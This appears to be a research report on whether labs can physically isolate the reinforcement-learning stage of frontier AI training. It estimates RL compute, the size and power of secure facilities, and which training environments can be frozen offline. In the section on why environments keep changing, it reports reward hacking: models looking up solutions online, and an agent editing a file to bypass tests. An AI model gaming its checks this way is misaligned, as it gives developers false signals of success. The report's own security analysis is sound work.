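The clearest disclosures of 2026 come from Cursor. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), Cursor says that it scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. If nearly all of this post-training was RL, then Cursor's RL compute rose from at least about 5 percent of pre-training compute for Composer 1 to over 100 percent within a few months, faster than Epoch AI projected.

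In May, Cursor went further, putting 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, the open model it was built on, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The 85 percent is not for RL alone, because "additional training" probably includes further pre-training of K2.5, which Cursor also did before RL for the previous version, Composer 2. The remaining 15 percent presumably covers K2.5 itself. Cursor did not train K2.5, so this figure is likely its own estimate of the compute used by the Chinese company Moonshot.

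Training with more compute requires more tasks, the constraint Epoch AI had warned about. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that the model improved so much during RL that it began to solve most of its training problems. The model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

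Unlike the leading laboratories, Cursor gets its base model for free. Epoch AI and Ord treat the point where RL matches pre-training in compute as a threshold, because beyond it more RL raises the total training cost almost in proportion. A company that never paid for pre-training has no such threshold, since RL and other post-training were its main training costs from the start. Cursor's RL compute exceeding its base model's pre-training compute is therefore weak evidence that the same happened at OpenAI or Anthropic. Cursor may soon provide a better test, because it says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

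*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives indirect evidence from Scale AI, which prepares training data for Google DeepMind, Meta and others. It quotes a product head at the company, who said that more than half of its training work involved RL in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is a share of one supplier's work, not a direct measure of compute. Such a supplier also does relatively little for pre-training, which mostly uses existing text.

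No company or outside estimate of RL compute appears to be public for any model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. The table separates developers' disclosures from outside estimates.

| Model | RL compute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | About 1% of pre-training | Outside estimate by Ord for the first reasoning models |
| o3 | Ten times o1's | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI read it |
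| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total | Developer's disclosure of the hours in *DeepSeek-R1*; the share is a calculation |
| Grok 4 (2025) | "At pretraining scale" | Disclosure by xAI, without a number |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Post-training above 100% of pre-training | Disclosure by Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | At most 85% of all compute | Disclosure by Cursor, probably including continued pre-training |

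### Final runs beside the rest of the laboratory

A defender of partial isolation can accept that RL now takes half or more of a model's training compute and still call the stage small. The defender would argue that the burden on a company depends on how much of its total compute must be isolated, and most of an AI company's compute never goes into final training runs.

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of training their released models, in an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give only their authors' views. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, they took 22.6 percent of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3 percent of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

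The Chinese figures combine disclosed spending with estimated training costs. MiniMax and Z.ai reported their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the computing operations behind each released model and converted them into dollars, running the calculation 50,000 times with different assumptions about utilisation and prices. MiniMax's result depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the final runs' share of the total falls to about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 percent. This estimate is too low because Denain and Wu could subtract Hailuo's training from the cost of final runs but could not subtract its research from the total.

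The final runs in this study include pre-training, so the RL stage alone used even less compute. If RL had made up half of OpenAI's final runs, isolating it would have affected about 5 percent of the company's research compute. On this measure, the first premise holds up well.

But these figures are already old for this purpose. OpenAI's are from 2024, when RL was a small part of a model's training, and the Chinese ones stop between June and September 2025. If a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on research compute, including $250 million on pre-training its released models and $250 million on RL, then a tenfold increase in RL alone would raise spending on final runs to $2.75 billion, more than half of the old budget. If the total budget quadrupled over the same period, final runs would make up about 14 percent of it. RL stays a small share of a laboratory's compute only as long as the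 rest of that compute keeps pace. An annual share also understates how many machines a run occupies while it lasts.

Denain and Wu caution that research jobs tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending.

The more serious difficulty is that when the final run is small, most of a laboratory's spending falls outside the isolated stage. Much of that spending goes into know-how that partial isolation protects poorly, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

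Some of the research compute outside the boundary would also go to RL. Epoch AI noted that developers may have to run many parallel experiments to find out which problems and scoring methods work, and that developing a reasoning model might cost far more in total than its main run. Experiments that use capable models with tools carry some of the final run's risk that a model will act on outside systems.

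### Whether RL will keep growing

Ord doubts that RL can grow much further. His evidence starts with two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. In one, a hundred times more inference (letting the finished model think for longer) raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. In the other, a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase added about 30 points for inference and 16 or 17 for RL, so RL needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord estimates that matching 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

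He checked this against o3. Over the four tenfold steps in OpenAI's chart, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent, or 15 or 16 points a step. He also compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5. Each time, the older model needed about three times as many tokens to match the newer one. That would fit if each new model used ten times the RL compute of the last, which is known for o3 but is a guess for GPT-5.

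Ord then estimated how much more RL compute would match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would need a million times more compute. By October 2025, he thought, the industry had already scaled RL by about that much while at most doubling the total cost of training, because RL had started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. He expected one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

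A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), offers an explanation. In pre-training, every token gives the model something to learn from, about 3 bits of information through most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model has to write a whole attempt before it learns anything, and the score then carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected information is:

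H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. For the invoicing bug, which the model repaired in 4 of 16 attempts, each result carries about 0.8 bits. One bit works out to 0.0001 bits per token over a 10,000-token attempt, and 0.000001 over a million-token task. The piece estimates that RL's disadvantage per hour of training is between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

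These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the piece warns against reading too much into them. The one bit about success is always relevant to the task, while many of the bits in pre-training describe things like the exact wording of a hastily written comment. Developers can also give richer feedback. Cursor, for example, trained Composer 2.5 partly with written hints about particular steps. A hint changes the probabilities that a teacher version of the model gives to words at that step, and training then moves the model towards the teacher's probabilities for that step only. This lets the model learn from a single step without waiting for the result of the whole attempt, which may include hundreds of steps.

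Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but takes his figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt". OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study at a much smaller scale, a tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with a method called Scaled RL as with GRPO, the common update rule. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so methods and tasks have probably improved since o1 and o3.

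The reply weakens Ord's number more than his general point. A slope twice as steep would halve the number of tenfold steps, reducing a factor of 10,000 to 100, but nobody has published such a slope for a frontier model. Epoch AI's argument that efficiency must have improved is plausible but also lacks measurements. The only public claim of this kind comes from xAI, which reported a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of its training for Grok 4.

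Developers also have reasons to keep spending on pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's reasoning scores, which are comparable to GPT-5's, to a larger computational budget, and its narrower knowledge of the world to less total training compute than leading closed models had. This fits Ord's suspicion that RL deepens a model's skill in the areas it trains on but adds little breadth. A laboratory that wants both depth and breadth will probably increase pre-training alongside RL, which would keep RL's share of training compute from approaching 100 percent.

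The disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI matters less for partial isolation than it seems to. If Ord is right, RL compute stops outgrowing the rest of training at about the point where it matches pre-training, and then grows in step with total training compute. In that case, a laboratory that isolated its RL would be isolating about half of the model's training. If Epoch AI is right, extra RL yields larger gains, so developers have more reason to go beyond that point, and the laboratory would be isolating most of the training.

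## The building, power and time an isolated run would need

A laboratory that wants to air-gap its RL has to plan a building for it, so it needs to know how many chips the run will occupy, how much power they will draw and for how long. Using offline environments instead doesn't require this planning, because the machines stay where they are.

### From operations to megawatts

Denain and Wu's cost equation gives the number of chips if the price is left out:

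chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

They use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 10 percent utilisation, which is within their main range of 5 to 20 percent for RL, one chip performs about 5.1 × 10²⁰ operations in 60 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations then needs about 19,500 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ about 195,000.

Colossus, the xAI data centre where Grok 4 was trained, had 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts (MW) of power. That is 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including each chip's share of cooling, networking and other equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has 1.1 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips, or about 1.6 kW per H100. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800. At 1.5 kW per chip, the smaller run would need about 29 MW and the larger one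 about 290 MW.

Both answers are inversely proportional to utilisation and to the length of the run. The table shows this for 10²⁶ operations. For 10²⁵, every figure is a tenth as large.

| Utilisation | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 780,000 chips, 1,170 MW | 390,000 chips, 585 MW | 195,000 chips, 293 MW |
| 10% | 390,000 chips, 585 MW | 195,000 chips, 293 MW | 98,000 chips, 146 MW |
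| 20% | 195,000 chips, 293 MW | 98,000 chips, 146 MW | 49,000 chips, 73 MW |

The largest entry is sixteen times the smallest for the same amount of training. The appendix to Denain and Wu's article considers utilisation as low as 1 percent, at which the 60-day run would need nearly 2 million chips.

A laboratory short of secure space could train for longer in a smaller building, but it would need just as many chip-hours. At 10 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 280 million chip-hours, which would cost $420 million to $840 million at Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Developers are also in a hurry. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model partly because doing the same at GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long while rivals were ahead in coding. The 60 days assumed here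 falls between the roughly four weeks Reflection AI spent on Beam's RL and the 90 to 165 days Epoch AI assumed for one large OpenAI training run.

### Why chips do less work in RL

Utilisation is lower in RL than the 15 to 35 percent that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, mostly because a model writes one token at a time in each attempt. The chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. In pre-training, a chip processes thousands of tokens of finished text at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Handling many attempts together lets them share each reading of the weights, but every attempt also needs memory for its own conversation, which limits how many fit.

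Tool use by agents can both raise and lower utilisation. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSE* that input made up 77 to 86 percent of all tokens in tasks where the model reads the environment's reply at every turn. Reading input takes a lot of arithmetic, so it should raise utilisation. But an agent also stops whenever a command runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *VenusRL* that, on rollout machines running a software task, the number of attempts being generated at once averaged only 76.5 percent of the configured number.

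Long attempts also waste chip time. According to *TIDE* (2026), when training waits for every attempt to finish, 17 to 40 percent of the chip-hours in each step are lost to idle or inefficient chips. Asynchronous training recovers much of this. In a comparison in *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), chips were active 45.2 percent of the time on average with a widely used synchronous framework and 93.2 percent with an asynchronous one. Such figures usually count a chip as active when it is doing any work at all, so a chip can be active 93 percent of the time and still complete only a tenth of the operations it is capable of.

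The trainers probably lose efficiency too, because agents' conversations are long. Reflection AI measured 21 percent utilisation in steady pre-training on sequences of about 16,000 tokens. When Beam was then trained to handle longer texts, utilisation fell to 13.7 percent at 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent at 512,000. The company's table of measurements has no entry for RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 31 to 32.5 percent in supervised fine-tuning of a much smaller model, so the upper part of the pre-training range is attainable. For RL, 10 percent is a reasonable working figure, but nobody has published a measurement at frontier scale to confirm it.

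### Trying the formula on real runs

Beam's pre-training is a good test of the formula because Reflection AI published nearly every input. The model uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, and Reflection AI counts six operations per active parameter per token. Over 23.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run used Nvidia's GB300, a newer chip with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It took 21.9 days at an average utilisation of 18 percent, so the formula gives about 4,400 chips, but Reflection AI used 6,144.

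Downtime explains most of the gap. The job had to recover 103 times, other work took over the cluster for 1.7 days, and only 77 percent of the run's duration went into progress that lasted. With that factor included, the formula gives about 5,700 chips, within 8 percent of the true number. The size of the building therefore depends on utilisation averaged over the run's full calendar time, including crashes. For Beam, this was about 14 percent, slightly below the bottom of Denain and Wu's range for pre-training. A figure from a smoothly running job would make the planned facility too small.

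Beam's RL stage used about 10,500 of the same chips for about four weeks, or up to 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pre-training. This comparison doesn't depend on an estimate of utilisation. Beam is the one large run with published figures for both stages, and its "final" stage used more chips than pre-training, and for longer. At 10 percent utilisation, the RL stage would have completed about 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.7 times as many as pre-training.

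The formula can also show when an outside estimate is implausible. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If half of these were RL, which is one way to read xAI's phrase "at pretraining scale", the RL would have taken 146 days on 200,000 chips at 10 percent utilisation. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, less than five months apart, so RL alone would have filled the whole interval. The other half would have added seven weeks at 30 percent utilisation, unless xAI had done it earlier.

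At least one of these assumptions is probably wrong. If utilisation was 20 percent, RL would have taken 73 days. It would also have taken 73 days if xAI meant that RL and pre-training took equal machine time. At 10 percent utilisation, against 30 percent for pre-training, RL would then account for only a quarter of the operations. The total could also be too high, as Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on public statements from xAI that "are often vague". The calendar isn't enough to tell which of the three explanations is right. A facility planned from an outside estimate of a rival's run could therefore easily be twice or half the size needed.

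### A hall or a campus

| Run or site | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| *INTELLECT-3*, at 1.5 kW a chip | 480 | 0.7 MW |
| Beam's RL, at 1.5 kW a chip | about 10,500 | 16 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations in 60 days at 10% | 19,500 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations in 60 days at 10% | 195,000 | 293 MW |
| New Carlisle | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 1,100 MW |

The figure for Beam is probably low, since newer chips each draw more power, though each also does more computation. With GB300 chips, the 10²⁵ run would need about 8,600 chips and the 10²⁶ run about 86,000.

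A company could put Prime Intellect's 480 chips in one secured room. Beam's fleet was larger but would still fit in a single large hall. Reflection AI used 64 chips in each 72-chip rack, so its RL run filled about 164 racks. A 60-day run of 10²⁶ operations would fill more than 1,300 racks of the same hardware. If it ran on H800s instead, it would take up more than a quarter of New Carlisle's computing power.

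Scale matters because the strictest schemes apply their building rules everywhere the weights are held. Besides shielding against radio emissions, Thiergart and colleagues require a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, conditioned power and soundproofing. Racks that process the protected models need separate shielded enclosures. Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the protected area must travel through hardened conduit or alarmed cabling, even if it only goes to the next building. Meeting these rules for a room of 480 chips is an ordinary job for a contractor who builds secure government facilities, but meeting them for 1,300 racks means designing a large part of a data-centre campus around them.

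If no single site has enough power, splitting the run brings back the delays between sites and means building all the protections again at each one. A laboratory might prefer a longer run at one site.

The draft SL5 Standard does not give prices for its requirements, but the cost of New Carlisle provides a baseline. Epoch AI puts that site's capital cost at $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent, so a site with 195,000 such chips would cost roughly $10 billion to build and equip without high-security construction. Each 10 percent that such construction added would be about $1 billion more, or $100 million for the 10²⁵ run. The true percentage could be well below 10, because chips probably make up most of the cost and shielding a hall costs the same whatever the chips inside it are worth.

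Planning time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Thiergart and colleagues write that such facilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", and the size of future runs is hard to predict. At some developers, RL compute has recently grown about tenfold in well under a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, a rate of about fivefold every two years. A laboratory that designs a secure hall in 2026 for a run in 2028 has to guess how large the run will be, and its utilisation is also uncertain by a factor of four. If the guess is too low, the laboratory can run the training more slowly or do part of it outside the hall.

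### The machines that host the sandboxes

An isolated run that trains agents also needs ordinary servers. Beam's run kept 110,000 rollouts going at once. If each had a sandbox of the typical size in the *Sandman* tests, with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, the run would have needed 220,000 virtual processors and about 860 TiB of memory, or roughly 860 servers with 1 TiB each. At an assumed 1 kW per server, they would draw less than 1 MW, compared with 16 MW for the chips. Some of Beam's tasks, such as mathematics, may not have needed a full sandbox, while grading a coding task takes a second one.

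The addition looks larger when measured in processors. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* puts today's AI data centres at roughly one processor for every four to eight GPUs. By that ratio, a site with Beam's chips would have 1,300 to 2,600 processors, most of them in use supporting the GPUs. If each processor provides 128 virtual processors, the sandboxes would need another 1,700, which a data centre built for pre-training would not have spare.

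Memory usually limits how many sandboxes a server can hold. Zhang and colleagues explain that sandboxes competing for processor time only slow down, but a server that runs out of memory can't start another sandbox, so operators reserve each sandbox's maximum memory in advance. In the production system the researchers profiled, sandboxes used only about 8 percent of a server's memory on average, and they accounted for more than 60 percent of non-GPU costs over three months. The researchers' own system packs sandboxes more tightly and lets attempts at the same task share memory. In their tests, it cut the cost of environments by up to 89 percent compared with a commercial service. An isolated site with a fixed number of servers would have good reason to adopt something similar.

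Too few servers would waste the expensive part of the facility. A rollout waiting for a sandbox still holds its place in the queue, as *Sandman* notes, so slow starts can reduce the number of finished rollouts that reach the trainers. Reflection AI avoided this by using more than 20 clusters across two cloud providers and four regions, partly because the run created sandboxes faster than a single cluster's control software could manage. An isolated laboratory could get around that limit by building many small clusters on one site. But it could not borrow cloud servers when demand jumped, so it would have to own enough for the busiest hour.

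### Shared chips and idle chips

A connected laboratory can borrow chips for RL from the rest of the company. Customer traffic comes in bursts, so companies install enough chips for the peak and leave many of them underused the rest of the time. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight chips and found that average utilisation of the processing units was 18.9 percent. They built a system that runs rollouts on customer-serving chips and gives them back whenever customers need them. It raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times compared with systems that had a fixed set of chips.

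An air gap rules this out, because chips that answer customers need a connection to the outside. Losing that flexibility matters because demand for rollouts varies a great deal. In one of the researchers' runs, the system sometimes had to generate 5.7 times the planned number of rollouts in a step to get enough worth learning from. A fleet sized for average demand would slow down in those steps, while one sized for the peak would sit partly idle in the others.

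How much a frontier laboratory would lose is less certain. Gao and colleagues tested models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and used traffic from a single day. A company that cannot meet demand would have fewer spare chips to lend, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has had to secure more compute as demand for its models grew.

Many developers also train on rented chips. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud providers and Z.ai appears to rent most of it. Larger companies, including Anthropic and Google, rent some of SpaceX's data-centre capacity. A tenant can't decide alone to cut a building's network links or rebuild its walls, and the landlord's staff would need the same vetting as the laboratory's own.

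The most expensive effect of size may be the idle time between runs. If a laboratory builds a facility of 195,000 chips and uses it for two 60-day RL runs a year, the chips stand idle for the other 245 days. At a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that idle time is worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion a year, about twice as much as the runs themselves. For a facility a tenth of the size, the loss is $170 million to $340 million. Rental prices slightly overstate the loss because an idle chip uses less electricity.

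Some chips stay in reserve even during a run. Reflection AI left eight free in every rack so that it could replace failures quickly, and ran less urgent jobs on them in the meantime. Inside an air gap, a laboratory could use its spare chips only for jobs that it was also willing to isolate. The spares would have to be on site from the start, since RAND's SL5 forbids plugging in outside devices even for urgent repairs.

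A laboratory can avoid idle chips in two ways. It can reconnect the facility between runs and use it for ordinary work, but before every run it then has to establish that nothing harmful got into the machines while they were online. This is hard to be sure of against the best-resourced states. Or it can keep the facility isolated and fill it with other work, such as pre-training, experiments and testing. The second option is probably cheaper, and it puts most of the model's development inside the boundary, which is close to what the SL5 Standard calls for.

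## What agent training environments connect to

To run reinforcement learning, a secure hall needs enough chips and servers, and also the tasks, software and scoring rules that the model practises on. The second premise of the argument for partial isolation is that the last stage of training is self-contained. If that is true, a laboratory could load all of these materials once and then cut the hall's outside connections.

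A run is self-contained if the laboratory can list everything the run needs, bring all of it inside before the run starts, and leave it unchanged until the run ends. Each condition can fail on its own. A laboratory can't list in advance the web pages a model will open, because they depend on how each attempt goes. It can list a payment company's service but can't bring it inside, because the service runs on the payment company's servers. It can bring in a scoring rule but may have to change it two weeks later because the model has learned to exploit it. Files that a model edits in its own sandbox don't count as changes, because the next attempt starts from the same saved image.

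Large training runs mix many kinds of task. If one kind needs a live connection, the laboratory has to keep the connection or drop those tasks.

### From mathematics problems to live services

| Environment | What it needs from outside | Can the laboratory freeze it? | What freezing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a checkable answer | The problem, the answer, a checking program | Yes | Almost nothing |
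| Code repository with tests | The code, the packages it depends on, the tests | Yes, after an offline check of every task | The few tasks that break without a network, and the freedom to install new packages |
| Simulated desktop | An operating system, copies of applications, made-up data | Yes | Realism, wherever the copy differs from the original |
| Web research | Any page the model may ask for | Only by substituting a stored part of the web | Current information and every page outside the store |
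| Task on another company's live service | The service, an account, its current data | No, only by substituting a simulation | Practice with the real service's faults and changes |
| Task that a model or a person scores | The judge's weights, or people's time | Yes for a fixed judge and written rules, no for live graders | Correction of scoring errors during the run |

The best public account of these environments is a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and frontier laboratories. The interviewees are anonymous, and some of them sell environments. According to the post, most mathematics problems need no environment because the model uses no tools. A million problems of two kilobytes each would fit on a memory stick. But one interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of training,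 and another found that training on it carried over less well to other abilities, so the easiest tasks to isolate may be losing importance.

Code is the next easiest. Amazon's engineers tested the effect of cutting the network on 500 reference patches (repairs known to be correct) from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems. *Sandman* reports that 15 patches got different verdicts under different conditions, and 11 of them, about 2 percent of the set, did so when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. A model that wrote a correct repair for one of those 11 tasks would presumably get no reward for it.

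The remedy takes little compute. Before training, Amazon's software checks that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails under the exact conditions of the run. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours a task. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks, according to Kourabi and Patel. Checking that many would take at most about 3,500 sandbox-hours, or a week on one server with 21 sandboxes. Cutting network access can also improve the scoring, because models sometimes cheat by looking up the solution online, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees.

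Some developers allow limited internet access. On DeepSeek's platform, each sandbox request has its own network rules, and the example in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* allows access to the public repository of Python packages but blocks the one for JavaScript. A laboratory that wants to allow package installation offline needs an internal copy of those repositories.

Simulated desktops cost more to make but are no harder to isolate. A vendor builds a copy of a travel site, a spreadsheet program or a financial terminal and fills it with invented data, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Kourabi and Patel write that simple website copies cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a virtual computer. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex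 product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Cheap copies are often bad. A researcher at one laboratory complained that the buggy websites "everyone" generates with AI are useless for training. A model that practises on a faulty copy will probably learn to work around faults that the real site does not have.

Web research fails the first condition of the definition. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote tasks that required finding very obscure facts online. Whoever writes such a task knows which page holds the answer and can store it. But the model also needs the pages it might open on the way, including misleading ones, because storing only the right pages would make the search trivial. OpenAI uses a large cached copy of the web, which it calls an "offline world" in its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*,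 a help page for a related product feature, advises against cached search when a task needs real-time information or one particular page. Training on a cached copy probably has the same limits.

Live services are hard to use in RL even when security isn't a concern. The update rule compares several attempts at the same task, so every attempt should start from the same state. If the task is to book the last table at a restaurant, the first successful attempt changes the task for the others. Websites also fail under the load. Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, recalled that as soon as training touched real websites, some were down and others hit capacity limits. Some companies don't want AI agents on their sites at all, and Amazon blocks most of them from its shop. A simulation solves these problems, so live services are used mostly for testing.

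Physical experiments are harder to replace. Periodic Labs, a start-up, is building a laboratory whose results will be used to score a model that designs materials. Kourabi and Patel note that one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days. A developer could put the robots inside the boundary, but samples and chemicals would still arrive throughout the run. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, Zhan argues that environments built on human opinion are "gameable by construction" and that the durable signal comes from the world itself. He invests in such companies, so he has a stake in the claim. If he is right, the most useful environments of the next few years will be the ones that depend most on the outside world.

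### When a model or a person does the scoring

A fixed judge model can be copied into the isolated system, but it is large and needs its own chips. Reflection AI used a fixed judge. A laboratory that rents its judge from another company would have to replace it with a model whose weights it holds.

People can't score a large run directly, whether or not it is isolated. One of Prime Intellect's 25-minute training steps includes 4,096 attempts. If each attempt took five minutes to grade, a step would need about 340 hours of grading, and about 800 people would have to grade at once to keep up. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, says its average pay is $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. At that rate, grading one step would cost about $38,000.

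So people do most of this work in advance. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a vendor that sells a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) for good slides, or to grade sample decks. A laboratory can bring a finished rubric inside and have a judge model apply it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes contractors who grade a model's latest outputs over online platforms. For that kind of grading, a laboratory has to send the outputs outside or bring the contractors in.

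### How many sandboxes, and how many different ones

The best-known figure for the size of agent training comes from a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Edward Sun of OpenAI said that his team was setting up "hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at the same time", all of which accessed the internet, and that this sometimes made training fail. In the same conversation, Chu said "thousands of VMs, maybe". The Decoder's article *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* repeated only the larger number.

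Sun's figure is plausible, at least by 2026 standards. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with about 160 servers, has run around 380,000 sandboxes at once and typically creates about 3 million a day. DeepSeek fits up to 800 small virtual machines on a server, so 200,000 of them would need 250 servers at that density. A machine with a full graphical browser takes more memory than most of DeepSeek's sandboxes, so OpenAI may have needed several times that many servers.

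Isolation is easier than these totals suggest, because most sandboxes are copies. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 a run, but each run used only 24 to 88 different images. A laboratory has to import each image only once. DeepSeek's tasks are more varied, so many of its images get little reuse. Its platform stores petabytes of them, but a petabyte fits on a few dozen disks.

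The difficulty is checking what is on the disks. RL uses far less data than pre-training, and in the Sequoia interview OpenAI's Isa Fulford called the amount "minuscule" by comparison. But pre-training data are mostly text, while an RL environment is software that runs on the laboratory's own machines, alongside a model that may find any weakness in it.

### The companies that build environments

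Outside companies supply much of this software. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sell environments, nearly all of them start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They believed Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen of them, while OpenAI bought from fewer vendors but spent more on data overall. Older data suppliers have also entered the business. Mercor, for example, bought an environment start-up in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

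The sums are large for such a young market. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts of six or seven figures a quarter and prices of $200 to $2,000 a task, with exclusive rights costing four to five times as much. Barber and Denain also cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, or nearly 1,400 a day to inspect. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

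A start-up with 20 employees would struggle to qualify as a source of software under RAND's SL5. Larger suppliers have had security problems too. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a leak of four terabytes of data from Mercor, after which Meta suspended its work with the company. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, some of it as environments. It found at least nine sellers, including Mercor and Surge AI, which also supply leading American developers. A capable state could try to reach those developers through the suppliers they share with Chinese laboratories, though sharing a supplier doesn't imply espionage.

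A laboratory can build its own environments instead. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, partly because laboratories want to keep their training priorities confidential. Building in-house removes the vendor from the chain, but the imports remain unless the builders also work inside the boundary.

### Why the environments keep changing

The third condition, that nothing changes until the run ends, is the hardest to meet, even for code and simulated desktops.

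One reason the tasks need to change during training is that the model improves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts at a task, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70 percent. A laboratory can prepare by importing a stock of tasks of widely varying difficulty, including some that the model can't yet do. But it has to guess how far the model will get, and Cursor had to add harder tasks during Composer 2.5's run. A program inside the boundary could generate some of the new tasks.

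Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, is harder to prepare for. Interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment, and a founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Developers can test a scoring rule against last year's model, but the model in training may find a trick that the older one missed. Amazon's trainer, for instance, now ignores changes to certain files because an earlier agent had changed one to bypass the tests. If a laboratory doesn't correct a faulty rule during a four-week run, it rewards the model for exploiting the fault until the run ends.

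Some tasks contain errors. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an audit of 138 of its problems found substantive faults in 59.4 percent. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is lower, but the benchmark was widely used, and purchased tasks get less public scrutiny. Huxiu also reports that AI developers have begun to measure how much each purchase improves a model and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess.

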